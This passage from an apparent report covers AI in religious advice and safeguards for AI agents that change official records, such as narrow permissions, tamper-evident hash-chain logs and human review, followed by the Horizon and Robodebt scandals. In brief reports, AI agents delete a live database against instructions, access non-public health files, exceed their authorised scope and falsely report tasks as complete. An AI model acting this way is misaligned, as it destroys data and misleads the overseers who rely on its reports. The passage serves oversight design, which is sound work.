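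The third step is the weakest. A rabbi needs learning, but learning alone doesn't make his rulings binding. In a Talmudic story, Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with his colleagues about whether an oven is ritually pure. A voice from heaven says he is right. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah is not in heaven, and the majority's ruling stands. If even a voice from heaven can't overrule the majority, perfect knowledge of the text is not enough to settle a case.

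Jewish law can also reject a perfect copy because of who made it. In 2014 a robot at the Jewish Museum in Berlin wrote out the Torah, but no synagogue could use the scroll for readings because a human scribe has to write such scrolls with the right intention.

The authority to bind a religious community comes from the community itself, not from knowledge of its texts. The community grants this authority in different ways for different acts.

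| Religious act | What makes it count | What happens if a machine does it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annulling a Catholic marriage | A judgment by judges whom the Church appointed | The couple are still married in the Church's eyes |
| Writing a Torah scroll | A scribe who writes with the right intention | The synagogue can't use the scroll |
| Certifying food as kosher | Shoppers' and rabbis' trust in the certifier | They accept the certificate or look for another |
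| Giving a *fatwa*, an opinion on Islamic law | Usually, the questioner's decision to follow it | The questioner may follow it anyway |

The last row offers the best defence of Harari's prediction. A woman with asthma might wonder during Ramadan whether using her inhaler breaks her fast, a point on which Muslim scholars disagree. If she asks a chatbot and does what it says, it has done the work of a *mufti*, a scholar who gives fatwas, and no scholar will know she asked. Believers can give chatbots authority just by asking them first, and if millions follow the answers, the most popular model's answer could become the usual practice without any council having approved it.

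Harari's prediction is therefore unconvincing for annulments but quite plausible for everyday advice, which most believers need far more often than they need a church court.

### Systems that answer religious questions

*Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Qatar that answers questions about Islam in Arabic and English. The system first classifies each question. If the user wants a verse of the Quran, it looks up the exact text and checks the quotation against it. For questions of Islamic law, it retrieves sources and cites them. Programs with fixed rules calculate inheritance shares and *zakat*, the alms that Muslims owe on their wealth, and allow for differences between schools of law.

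Fixed rules suit inheritance well. If a man leaves £24,000 to a wife, a son and a daughter, with no other heirs, Sunni rules give the wife an eighth, or £3,000. The son receives twice as much as the daughter, so they get £14,000 and £7,000. A tested program won't make the arithmetic mistakes that a language model might. Someone still has to decide whether a disputed gift belongs to the estate.

Catholics can use Magisterium AI, which answers questions from church documents and cites them. But a religious chatbot can easily appear to hold an office. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an American organisation that explains and defends the faith, launched a chatbot named Father Justin that looked like a priest. Users reported that it had offered absolution, which has no sacramental effect unless a priest gives it, and the organisation quickly removed the title and the clerical collar.

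Some AI tools for rabbinic texts leave the ruling to the rabbi. Software from Dicta, an Israeli non-profit, adds vowels to Hebrew texts and finds quotations from the Bible and the Talmud in them. A rabbi can check both against the sources before relying on them.

### How often the answers are wrong

Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models on 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic. Overall scores ranged from 39.8 to 93.8 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The table compares the best model with Fanar-Sadiq and the general-purpose Fanar model.

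| Questions | Fanar | Fanar-Sadiq | Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quran | 56.9% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| Hadith, all kinds | 66.5% | 72.9% | 93.0% |
| Hadith, authenticity only | 40.1% | 47.4% | 82.9% |
| Islamic law | 74.5% | 77.4% | 89.1% |

Fanar-Sadiq's advantage over Fanar is largest for the Quran, where a system can look up the answer in a fixed text. It is much smaller for grading hadiths.

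Even 82.9 per cent probably overstates Gemini 3 Flash's ability. The questions left out the chains of narrators, so the models had to grade each report without the main evidence a scholar would use. The "fabricated" reports were lines from Arabic poems, which are presumably easier to spot than a skilful forgery. If a quarter of the questions used poems and Gemini 3 Flash recognised them all, it graded only about 77 per cent of the real reports correctly.

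Models do worse when they have to write their own answers. *IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions from 38 legal texts. GPT-5 did best, with 67.65 per cent of its answers fully correct. The researchers classed 21.25 per cent as hallucinations, a category that includes every incorrect answer, not just invented rulings. All but one of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

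Models often did worse at listing the exact conditions in a text than at seemingly harder tasks, such as finding the reason behind a rule. Elmahjub and colleagues suggest that fluent general reasoning can hide a lack of precise knowledge. This is a serious weakness in a record-keeper because a record-keeper's first duty is to get the text right.

The models also tended to accept mistakes in the question. One question concerned *salam*, a contract in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. It asked for the eight things that Abu Hanifa, the founder of one of the schools of law, required such a contract to state. He required six. Llama 4 Maverick listed eight, including some that aren't in the source. Six of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent of such false premises, and the worst accepted 86 per cent. People who ask for religious advice often start from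 a misunderstanding, which a good scholar would correct before answering.

A model can avoid errors by declining to answer. In an earlier test that Elmahjub and colleagues describe, Gemini declined 90 per cent of questions and got 1 per cent wrong. If both figures are shares of all the questions, it got about one in ten of its answers wrong.

Grading fatwas is also difficult. Under the grading instructions in *SAHM* (2026), a test of Arabic financial and Islamic-law reasoning, an AI grader can award up to four points out of ten for the right ruling and its justification, and up to two for avoiding mistakes that would change the fatwa. In principle, an answer could contain such a mistake and still score eight. A fatwa office would do better to fail any such answer.

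### Leanings between schools and faiths

The four main Sunni schools of law accept one another as valid, so a question can have four correct answers. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models on 800 such questions without naming a school. Gemini 3 Flash chose each school about equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time. The researchers report that only Claude Opus 4.5's preference remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of models tested. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.1's result if GPT-5.1 answered all 800 questions, because it would have given about 285 Hanbali answers, compared with 200 in an even split.

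A Muslim who follows the Maliki school could receive a Hanbali ruling from an AI system without knowing it. The ruling would be correct by Hanbali standards, so a check for factual errors wouldn't catch the mismatch. The system can reduce this risk by asking which school the person follows and naming the school its ruling comes from.

Models also lean towards some religions. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, told 20 models that a lifelong follower of one faith felt drawn to another, using all 182 ordered pairs of 14 religious and non-religious identities. Another model scored each reply from 1 (strongly discouraging the change) to 7 (strongly encouraging it). On average, the models favoured joining and staying in the Catholic, Bahá'í and Sikh faiths, and disfavoured joining or staying in atheism, agnosticism and Jehovah's Witnesses. No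 model openly urged anyone to convert.

Israelsen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because faiths differ in how readily they accept new members and in what they demand of them. Most of the researchers work at Brigham Young University, which belongs to a church included in the study, but their method is open enough for others to repeat.

AI models can also influence people by leaving religion out of their answers. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) compared models' answers to everyday ethical questions with 1,125 people's ratings of how relevant religious ideas, practices and leaders were to those questions. The models generally said little about religion. For example, someone who asks whether to forgive a brother may get sensible advice that doesn't suggest prayer or talking to a priest.

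### How believers respond to machine preachers

*Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, reports the best-known experiments. The first took place at Kodai-ji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto where a robot called Mindar preaches a 25-minute sermon on the Heart Sutra. According to The Medical Republic's *Gimme that old time human-mediated religion*, the researchers surveyed 422 visitors over six weeks. In Scientific American, the researchers write that people rated Mindar as less credible than the temple's monks. Of those who had watched the robot, 68 per cent donated to the temple, compared with 80 per cent of the other visitors.

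The visitors had chosen whether to watch, and people who came to see a robot may have been less devout to begin with. The next study avoided this problem by randomly assigning Taoists to hear a passage of the Tao Te Ching from a human or a robot. In a third study, Christians read a sermon after learning that a person or a chatbot had written it, then reported their religious commitment. The researchers say both studies replicated the first result.

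They attribute the effect to credibility. Believers want to see that a preacher believes the message and makes sacrifices for it, such as celibacy, and a robot can do neither. Language models don't claim much religious belief when asked. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), people's average confidence was 5.39 for religious beliefs and 5.93 for scientific ones. Models asked for their own confidence averaged between 2.10 and 3.38 for the religious beliefs and between 5.48 and 6.07 for the scientific ones.

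These experiments are some evidence against replacing preachers, but we can learn less from them about advice. The woman with the inhaler wants a quick answer, and she might trust a chatbot for that even if she wouldn't sit through a sermon from one. To find out, researchers would have to give believers the same ruling from either a scholar or a machine and record whether they follow it.

### What religious bodies say

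The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note written by two of its departments and approved by Pope Francis, holds that only humans are truly moral agents, so people must bear ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI. It adds that those who follow an AI system's results are responsible for the power they have delegated to it. The note also warns that treating AI as a substitute for God would be idolatry, and that AI could be more seductive than older idols because it can "speak", or seems to.

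Pope Leo XIV has since addressed the subject in an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's *Rerum Novarum*, the letter on labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its subject as safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. According to a commentary also titled *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical goes beyond *Antiqua et Nova* mainly in scope and authority, since an encyclical carries the full weight of the Church's social teaching.

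An encyclical doesn't normally amend church law, so canon law still governs Maria's case. A church court could let an AI system transcribe her witnesses' statements or list missing documents. But the judges have to reach moral certainty from the evidence themselves, so they can't sign a draft judgment without reading the file.

Islam and Judaism have no central authority like the pope, so no single statement represents all Muslims or all Jews. Elmahjub and colleagues report that Muslim scholars have widely warned against unvetted AI systems issuing rulings, because such systems lack an understanding of context, moral integrity and human judgement. Some developers agree. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (2026) states that its models are for research, not for issuing fatwas or replacing scholars.

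In January 2023, Jewish and Muslim representatives, including a member of the council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate and the head of the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, joined the Vatican in signing the Rome Call for AI Ethics. One of its principles is that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The Rome Call covers AI in general, so it doesn't settle who may answer a question about fasting.

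If a council of scholars only forbids machine rulings, it won't reach the woman with the inhaler, because she never asks the council. The council might reach her by offering its own service that gives her school's position, cites the source and refers doubtful cases to a named scholar.

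## Building controls around an AI record-keeper

Referring doubtful religious questions to a named scholar is one control, but an institution that lets an AI system change an authoritative record needs several. It makes sense to start with controls that limit what the system can do, so that people can concentrate on the mistakes that remain.

### Narrow access rights

Rabanser and colleagues recount that in 2025 Replit's AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. In 2026 AI agents accessed non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

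Three incidents show why an instruction is a weak limit on an agent, though they are too few to establish how often agents exceed their authority. A model usually follows its instructions but occasionally doesn't. A separate program enforces permissions, and it blocks a forbidden command whatever the model produces. If the Replit assistant's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the command would have failed.

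To work on Anna Weber's housing benefit claim, an AI agent has to read her file and propose changes to a few fields. It doesn't need other families' files or the right to delete anything, and its access can end when her claim closes. Permission to read deserves as much care as permission to write, because an office can't undo a disclosure the way it can correct a wrong entry.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change its own instructions, permissions or log, or the record's backups. Otherwise one misread letter could lead it to remove the limits meant to contain its mistakes.

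A cap on the number of entries is crude but useful. An agent that makes 40 entries a minute can make 19,200 in an eight-hour night. With a cap of 500, staff who find a fault in the morning have at most 500 entries to re-examine. The cap also creates a backlog in busy weeks.

### Rules that reject impossible entries

An agent that is allowed to change only Anna's rent can still enter the wrong rent, so the next control is an ordinary program that checks each proposed entry against fixed rules before the entry reaches the record. A land registry's program could reject a transfer if the title number doesn't exist or the seller isn't the registered owner. Such a program could also check the entry against the task, and block a change to the son's date of birth if the task was to correct the rent.

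Chun, whose company sells accounting software with such checks built in, argues that a 20 per cent error rate is manageable with validation and review between the model and the books. That depends on the kind of error. Fixed rules catch impossible entries, but most mistakes by capable models are plausible. If Anna's rent is €650 and the agent enters €560, no rule will flag the entry, because plenty of flats cost €560.

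The office also has to decide what happens to a rejected entry. An agent that keeps getting back an unbalanced ledger entry, for example, may simply change the figures until they balance, so it would be safer to allow one retry and then send the case to a person. Somebody should also read the rejections to find faulty rules, such as one that requires a surname and so holds up every claimant who has only one name.

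Rules can also screen incoming documents. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a system for institutional decisions that scans each case for wording intended to force an approval. In one test case, an appeal against a health insurer's refusal, the scan detected coercive language and the system put the case on hold. Someone who knows which phrases trigger the scan can avoid them, so the scan mainly helps against clumsy attempts.

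### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means that no single party can both make an entry and approve it. In a traditional office, the clerk who adds a new supplier can't also approve payments to it. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and a colleague may notice careless mistakes.

An institution can copy this arrangement with two AI agents, one to make entries and one to approve them. As with an AI auditor, the benefit depends on whether the two agents make different mistakes. Suppose 1 per cent of 200,000 entries are wrong and a first reviewer catches 70 per cent of those 2,000 errors, leaving 600.

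| Who checks the entries | Wrong entries left |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody | 2,000 |
| One reviewer | 600 |
| A second reviewer who is independent and also catches 70% | 180 |
| A second reviewer who shares the first one's blind spots and catches 30% of the rest | 420 |

The second reviewer has to read all 200,000 entries whether or not it is independent. At $1 per entry, each extra error found costs about $480 if the reviewer is independent and about $1,100 if not.

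Recent research suggests that AI reviewers are often closer to the last row. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares language models' choices of the better of two answers with trusted labels. Its main panel of ten judges consisted of five small open models, each used with two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors, ρ, was 0.21, where 0 means the errors are unrelated. The ten judges therefore carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges, according to the formula *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where *n* is the number of judges.

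Stronger models had more errors in common. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have by chance. If two models each got 8 items in 100 wrong, both would be wrong on about 0.6 of the 100 by chance. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong on about 5, so a second model checking the first would miss about five of its eight mistakes.

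Buying the second model from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between strong models from different suppliers (0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models from the same supplier shared more errors, but the difference was small. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Models that graded others gave weaker models too much credit, especially those from their own supplier. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

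A check by a different kind of AI isn't necessarily independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors.

Combining strong and weak models is more promising. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six strong ones, the panel went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its majority vote became more accurate, rising from 90.0 to 91.5 per cent. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3 per cent without the other models, so independence doesn't fully make up for weaker judgement.

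These studies mostly tested models on judging answers, and two models may well share fewer errors when they check a recorded rent against a lease. Until an office measures this on its own cases, it should use a second model as a cheap way to catch some errors and have a person approve any entry where a mistake would be expensive.

Institutions also need to separate people's duties. One person should edit the agent's instructions, another should approve the edit, and neither should control the log.

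### An append-only log

An append-only log accepts new entries, but earlier entries can't be changed without detection. It lets an institution find out later what the agent did, even if someone would prefer to hide it.

Such logs often use a *hash function*, a program that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In a *hash chain*, the program computes each entry's code from the previous entry's code and the new content:

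hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, cᵢ is the content of entry *i*, and ‖ joins the two pieces of text. Seck's design uses SHA-256, a standard function whose codes are usually written as 64 characters.

A simplified example shows how the chain exposes a change. The starting code is 1, and each new code is the last three digits of the rent plus 7 times the previous code. Over three years the office records rents of €620, €650 and €680. Somebody later changes the €650 to €560.

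| Entry | Original rent | Original code | Rent after the change | Recomputed code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €620 | 627 | €620 | 627 |
| 2 | €650 | 039 | €560 | 949 |
| 3 | €680 | 953 | €680 | 323 |

The second code was 7 × 627 + 650 = 5,039, shortened to 039. With a rent of €560, the calculation gives 949, so anyone who recomputes the codes sees that the second entry no longer matches its code. If the forger replaces 039 with 949, the third entry no longer matches its code, so the forger has to replace that one too, and so on to the end of the log.

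A forger who controls the whole log can do that and produce a consistent chain. The office therefore needs to give the latest code to an outsider, such as its auditor, at the end of each day. The forged chain ends in 323, but the auditor holds 953, and the forger can't change the auditor's copy. Comparing the codes also exposes someone who deletes the most recent entries.

Someone could easily change the text without changing its toy code, because a rent of €1,650 also gives 039. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same code.

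The chain proves that nobody has altered an entry since the auditor received the code, but not that the entry was true. If the agent misread the lease and entered €560 in the first place, the chain will protect that mistake just as it would a correct entry. It also can't reveal a document that the agent received but never entered.

Seck cites research in which agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed otherwise. The software that carries out the agent's commands should therefore write the log, rather than the agent. In Seck's design, the log also contains the agent's choice of each next step and its stated reason, recorded before the step runs so that nobody can invent a better reason afterwards.

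### Sampling by people

People have to compare some entries with the original documents, because neither rules nor a log can reveal an entry that is plausible but wrong. The sample sizes given earlier assume that reviewers notice every error in the entries they check, which automation bias makes doubtful.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles who help people apply for public benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion with every question, and the researchers chose in advance which suggestions would be wrong. On questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw no suggestion were right 38 per cent of the time. A correct suggestion raised this by about 35 percentage points, and a wrong one lowered it by 18.

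On these figures, suggestions look worthwhile even from a chatbot that is right only slightly more than a third of the time. On easy questions, however, a correct suggestion added only about 10 points to accuracy, while a wrong one cut it from 75 per cent to about 25 per cent. The chatbot would therefore have to be right more than 80 per cent of the time for its suggestions to do more good than harm. This estimate rests on only four questions, but it is worrying because most caseworkers could have avoided these mistakes on their own.

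The caseworkers also couldn't tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between the accuracy they perceived and the chatbot's actual accuracy was 0.04, practically zero. They ignored a lot of good advice too, scoring 76 per cent with chatbots that were at least 96 per cent accurate.

Experience helps people resist an AI's mistakes, but perhaps not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and a few good weeks in an office might have the same effect.

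Labelling a decision as AI-made can make people less critical of it. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* reports that more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed AI had given it. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that the label widened the gap in fairness by 22 per cent.

Other studies found little or no automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews 13 studies, of which nine found the bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The bias was much weaker or absent where experts did something close to their real job. The caseworkers and radiologists are exceptions, though both groups knew they were taking part in research. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated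 Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) found that staff in a real child welfare agency disregarded scores in the middle of the range, so officials don't simply defer to a machine's output. An office can influence the task, the interface and accountability, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the strength of the bias seems to vary with all three.

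One way to improve human review of an AI's records is to make entries easy to reject. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who did not. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who favoured automation. A reviewer should therefore be able to reject an entry with one click and leave the correction to a colleague, and a manager choosing reviewers might prefer people who are sceptical of AI.

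The office can also have reviewers read the documents before they see the AI system's entry. An officer who reads €650 in Anna's lease and writes it down will notice that the system entered €560, even if they trust the system. This takes nearly as long as doing the work by hand, so it suits a sample better than the whole caseload.

### When to send a case to a person

A random sample misses most individual errors, so an institution also needs a way to pick out risky entries before they take effect. By the earlier cost calculation, if a review costs *c* and catches a share *k* of errors, it is worthwhile when *q*, the chance that the entry is wrong, is greater than *c*/(*kL*), where *L* is again the cost of an undetected error. If a thorough review costs $10 and catches 80 per cent of errors, this threshold is 2.5 per cent for a $500 error and about 0.06 per cent, or one entry in 1,600, for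 a $20,000 error.

The hard part is estimating *q* for a single entry. One could ask the model how confident it is, but as the reliability tests showed, even new models often can't tell their likely failures from their successes.

Signals that an ordinary program can compute are harder to inflate. Seck's design measures the share of required sources that returned any data and the share of applicable rules that the system checked. It also has the model argue against its own conclusion, and a conclusion that keeps failing this test goes to a person. A registry could add other signals, such as two runs that give different results or a name that doesn't match. Some entries should go to a person regardless of the signals, including any that would end a family's benefit.

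The threshold for human review must also fit the staff available. If it sends 2,000 cases a week to people who can read 300 carefully, they will probably approve most of them at a glance. The office then has to hire more reviewers or give the agent less to do.

### A small test of referral

Seck tested the design on 11 appeals against a health insurer's refusal to approve a treatment. The right outcome might be to overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part, or send it back because the refusal notice was defective. Depending on the state of the evidence, the design lets a decision through, lets it through with a 10 per cent chance of later review, requires a person's approval, or puts the case on hold. It can move a case only to a stricter level.

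Seck compared it with two common prompting methods. ReAct reached a decision in a single pass, and Plan-and-Solve wrote a plan before deciding.

| | Seck's design | ReAct | Plan-and-Solve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reported accuracy | 91% | 55% | 45% |
| Reported silent errors | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Correct decisions in the case-by-case results | 9 of 11 | 5 of 11 | 4 of 11 |

The reported percentages correspond to 10, 6 and 5 correct decisions, but the paper's case-by-case results show only 9, 5 and 4. By those results, the two baselines made 6 and 7 errors. Seck's design made 2 and sent both to a person, so it still made no silent errors.

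This evidence is weak. Seck designed the system, chose the cases to expose the faults the system was meant to fix, and scored the results. The paper acknowledges that 11 cases are too few for confidence in the accuracy figures. The comparison of silent errors is also lopsided because the baselines could not refer cases, so all their errors were silent.

The design also referred more than half of the cases to a person, six or seven of the 11 depending on which of the paper's accounts is correct. Picking cases at random would have included both errors 27 per cent of the time with six cases and 38 per cent with seven. No reviewers took part, so the test can't show whether they would have corrected the two errors or approved them.

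In both cases where the refusal was justified, Plan-and-Solve correctly identified in its plan that the patient didn't meet the criteria, but then overturned the refusal anyway, even though its instructions stated that upholding a refusal could be correct. A fixed rule could catch this error by comparing the decision with the system's own findings and blocking an approval when the criteria aren't met and no exception applies.

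### Restoring earlier records

Some errors will get past these controls, so the institution must be able to return the record to an earlier state. Many institutions keep backups, but a backup that nobody has tried to restore may turn out to be incomplete or unreadable when it is needed.

Restoring a whole database suits a case like Replit's, where the data was gone, but works badly for silent errors. If an agent has misread one type of lease for three weeks, restoring the copy from before the fault would also erase three weeks of correct entries. The office needs to reverse only the affected entries, which it can find in the log. Staff may have changed some of those files since, for instance because Anna has moved, and a person has to resolve those cases by hand. Each reversal should be a new dated entry, like any other correction.

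How long an office keeps backups should depend on how long errors in the record usually stay hidden, which for a land title can be years. If the office keeps backups for 30 days and discovers a fault 90 days after it began, every copy already contains the wrong entries.

An agent can also cause records to be destroyed even without permission to delete them. Offices assign each document a retention period, and ordinary software deletes the document when that period ends. Nigel Carruthers-Taylor warns in IDM that an AI system which misclassifies a valuable record can give it a short retention period, so the record disappears on schedule and nothing looks wrong. An office can keep expired documents in a separate store for some months and require a person to approve the deletion of important types.

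Staff could test restoration every few months by picking 50 files at random, rebuilding them in a separate system as they stood on an earlier date, and comparing them with the log. They should also time the exercise, because an office that needs three weeks to restore its files has to know how it will pay claimants in the meantime.

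## When the official record is wrong

An institution can correct an entry only after someone there accepts that it is wrong. In three well-documented cases from Britain, Australia and the United States, that took years. The systems involved were ordinary software, not language models, and much of the harm occurred because people were willing to believe them.

### The Post Office's Horizon accounts

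In 1999 Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Postmasters, who run branches under contract, regularly compared their cash and stock with the balance in Horizon. If the branch held less than Horizon showed, the Post Office treated the shortfall as the postmaster's debt.

Suppose a branch receives £5,000 in cash and a software fault records the delivery twice. Horizon then shows £10,000, so the branch appears to be £5,000 short although nobody has taken anything. The postmaster will get the same result if she recounts the cash, and she doesn't have the technical records she would need to find the fault.

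The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees knew before Horizon was installed that it could produce false losses and gains. Some Post Office employees, including senior ones, also knew or should have known. The Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

From 2000 to 2013 the Post Office brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, using Horizon's figures as evidence that money was missing. Public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland also relied on these figures. According to the BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal*, prosecutors charged about 1,000 people, and only 50 to 60 were not convicted. The Inquiry puts the share acquitted at roughly 7.5 per cent but says nobody knows the exact figure. The Post Office also wrongly held many thousands of people liable for losses that never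 happened. Some lost a few hundred pounds or less, while others went to prison, became bankrupt or fell seriously ill.

Postmasters began complaining almost as soon as the Post Office installed the system. About 555 of them eventually sued, and in 2019 a High Court judge accepted their main arguments. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case. The Post Office's response to the Inquiry, *We apologise unreservedly*, gives a total of over £1.2 billion in redress paid to 9,100 people.

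### Why courts presumed that the computer was right

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in England and Wales to show that nobody had misused the computer, and that it had worked properly or that any faults had not affected the output (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't.

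A defendant can in theory rebut the presumption, but evidence of a fault is usually inside a system that someone else controls. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed restoring section 69, argued that the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof in some cases.

The presumption can also mislead a court when a system is right nearly all the time. Suppose 10,000 branches submit accounts in one month. Theft causes a shortfall in 5 of them, and a software fault creates a false one in 10 others. The software is right for 99.9 per cent of the branches, but 10 of the 15 shortfalls it reports are false. A court trying a postmaster needs to know how often a reported shortfall is real.

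Reform has been slow. The government's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Chakrabarti proposed a milder change than restoring section 69. It would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. According to Hansard, the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases, and Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal. One peer objected that changing the rules would leave the presumption in place.

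The *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, mention "potentially severe consequences" if somebody had to prove in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved narrower changes to encourage compliance with existing conditions for hearsay evidence, and sent them to ministers for consultation with peers. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, did not change the rules on hearsay. The presumption therefore survived at least until the summer of 2026.

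The committee's worry is reasonable, because phone records, bank statements and camera footage appear in many trials. But Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the postmasters, told the House of Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements and that their criminal courts still function. Chakrabarti's March proposal would also have avoided most of the extra work, since most computer evidence goes unchallenged. It might not help a postmaster who has never heard of the faults, though, because she may not know there is anything to challenge. Requiring the system's owner to disclose known faults would help her more.

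American federal courts are also still considering the matter. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (May 2026) recommended no action for now on a proposed rule for machine-generated evidence, but the committee plans to study a revised version.

### How Robodebt created false debts

In 2015, Australia's government introduced a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the government's tax records often covered a whole year. The scheme spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

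Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. Priya earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and has no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 in earnings over all 26 fortnights.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
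| Priya's income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she was entitled to | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit she received | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the false debt comes to A$5,850. If Priya had earned the same amount every fortnight, averaging would not have created a false debt. The method therefore worked worst for people with casual or seasonal jobs, who often need benefits between periods of work.

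To clear the debt, Priya has to prove what she earned each fortnight. That may require old payslips, since the scheme went back to the financial year 2010-11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that disadvantage, disability or distress left some people unable to respond to the letters.

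*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. In the preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes calls income averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology". The summary in the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government continued until November 2019. In 2020 it decided to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Holmes identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from debt notices and was confident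 there had been other such tragedies, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*.

### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a $47 million system that decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) quotes a state report that describes the system as designed to run without human intervention. MiDAS sometimes approved and paid benefits, then reversed its approval and treated the payment as fraud.

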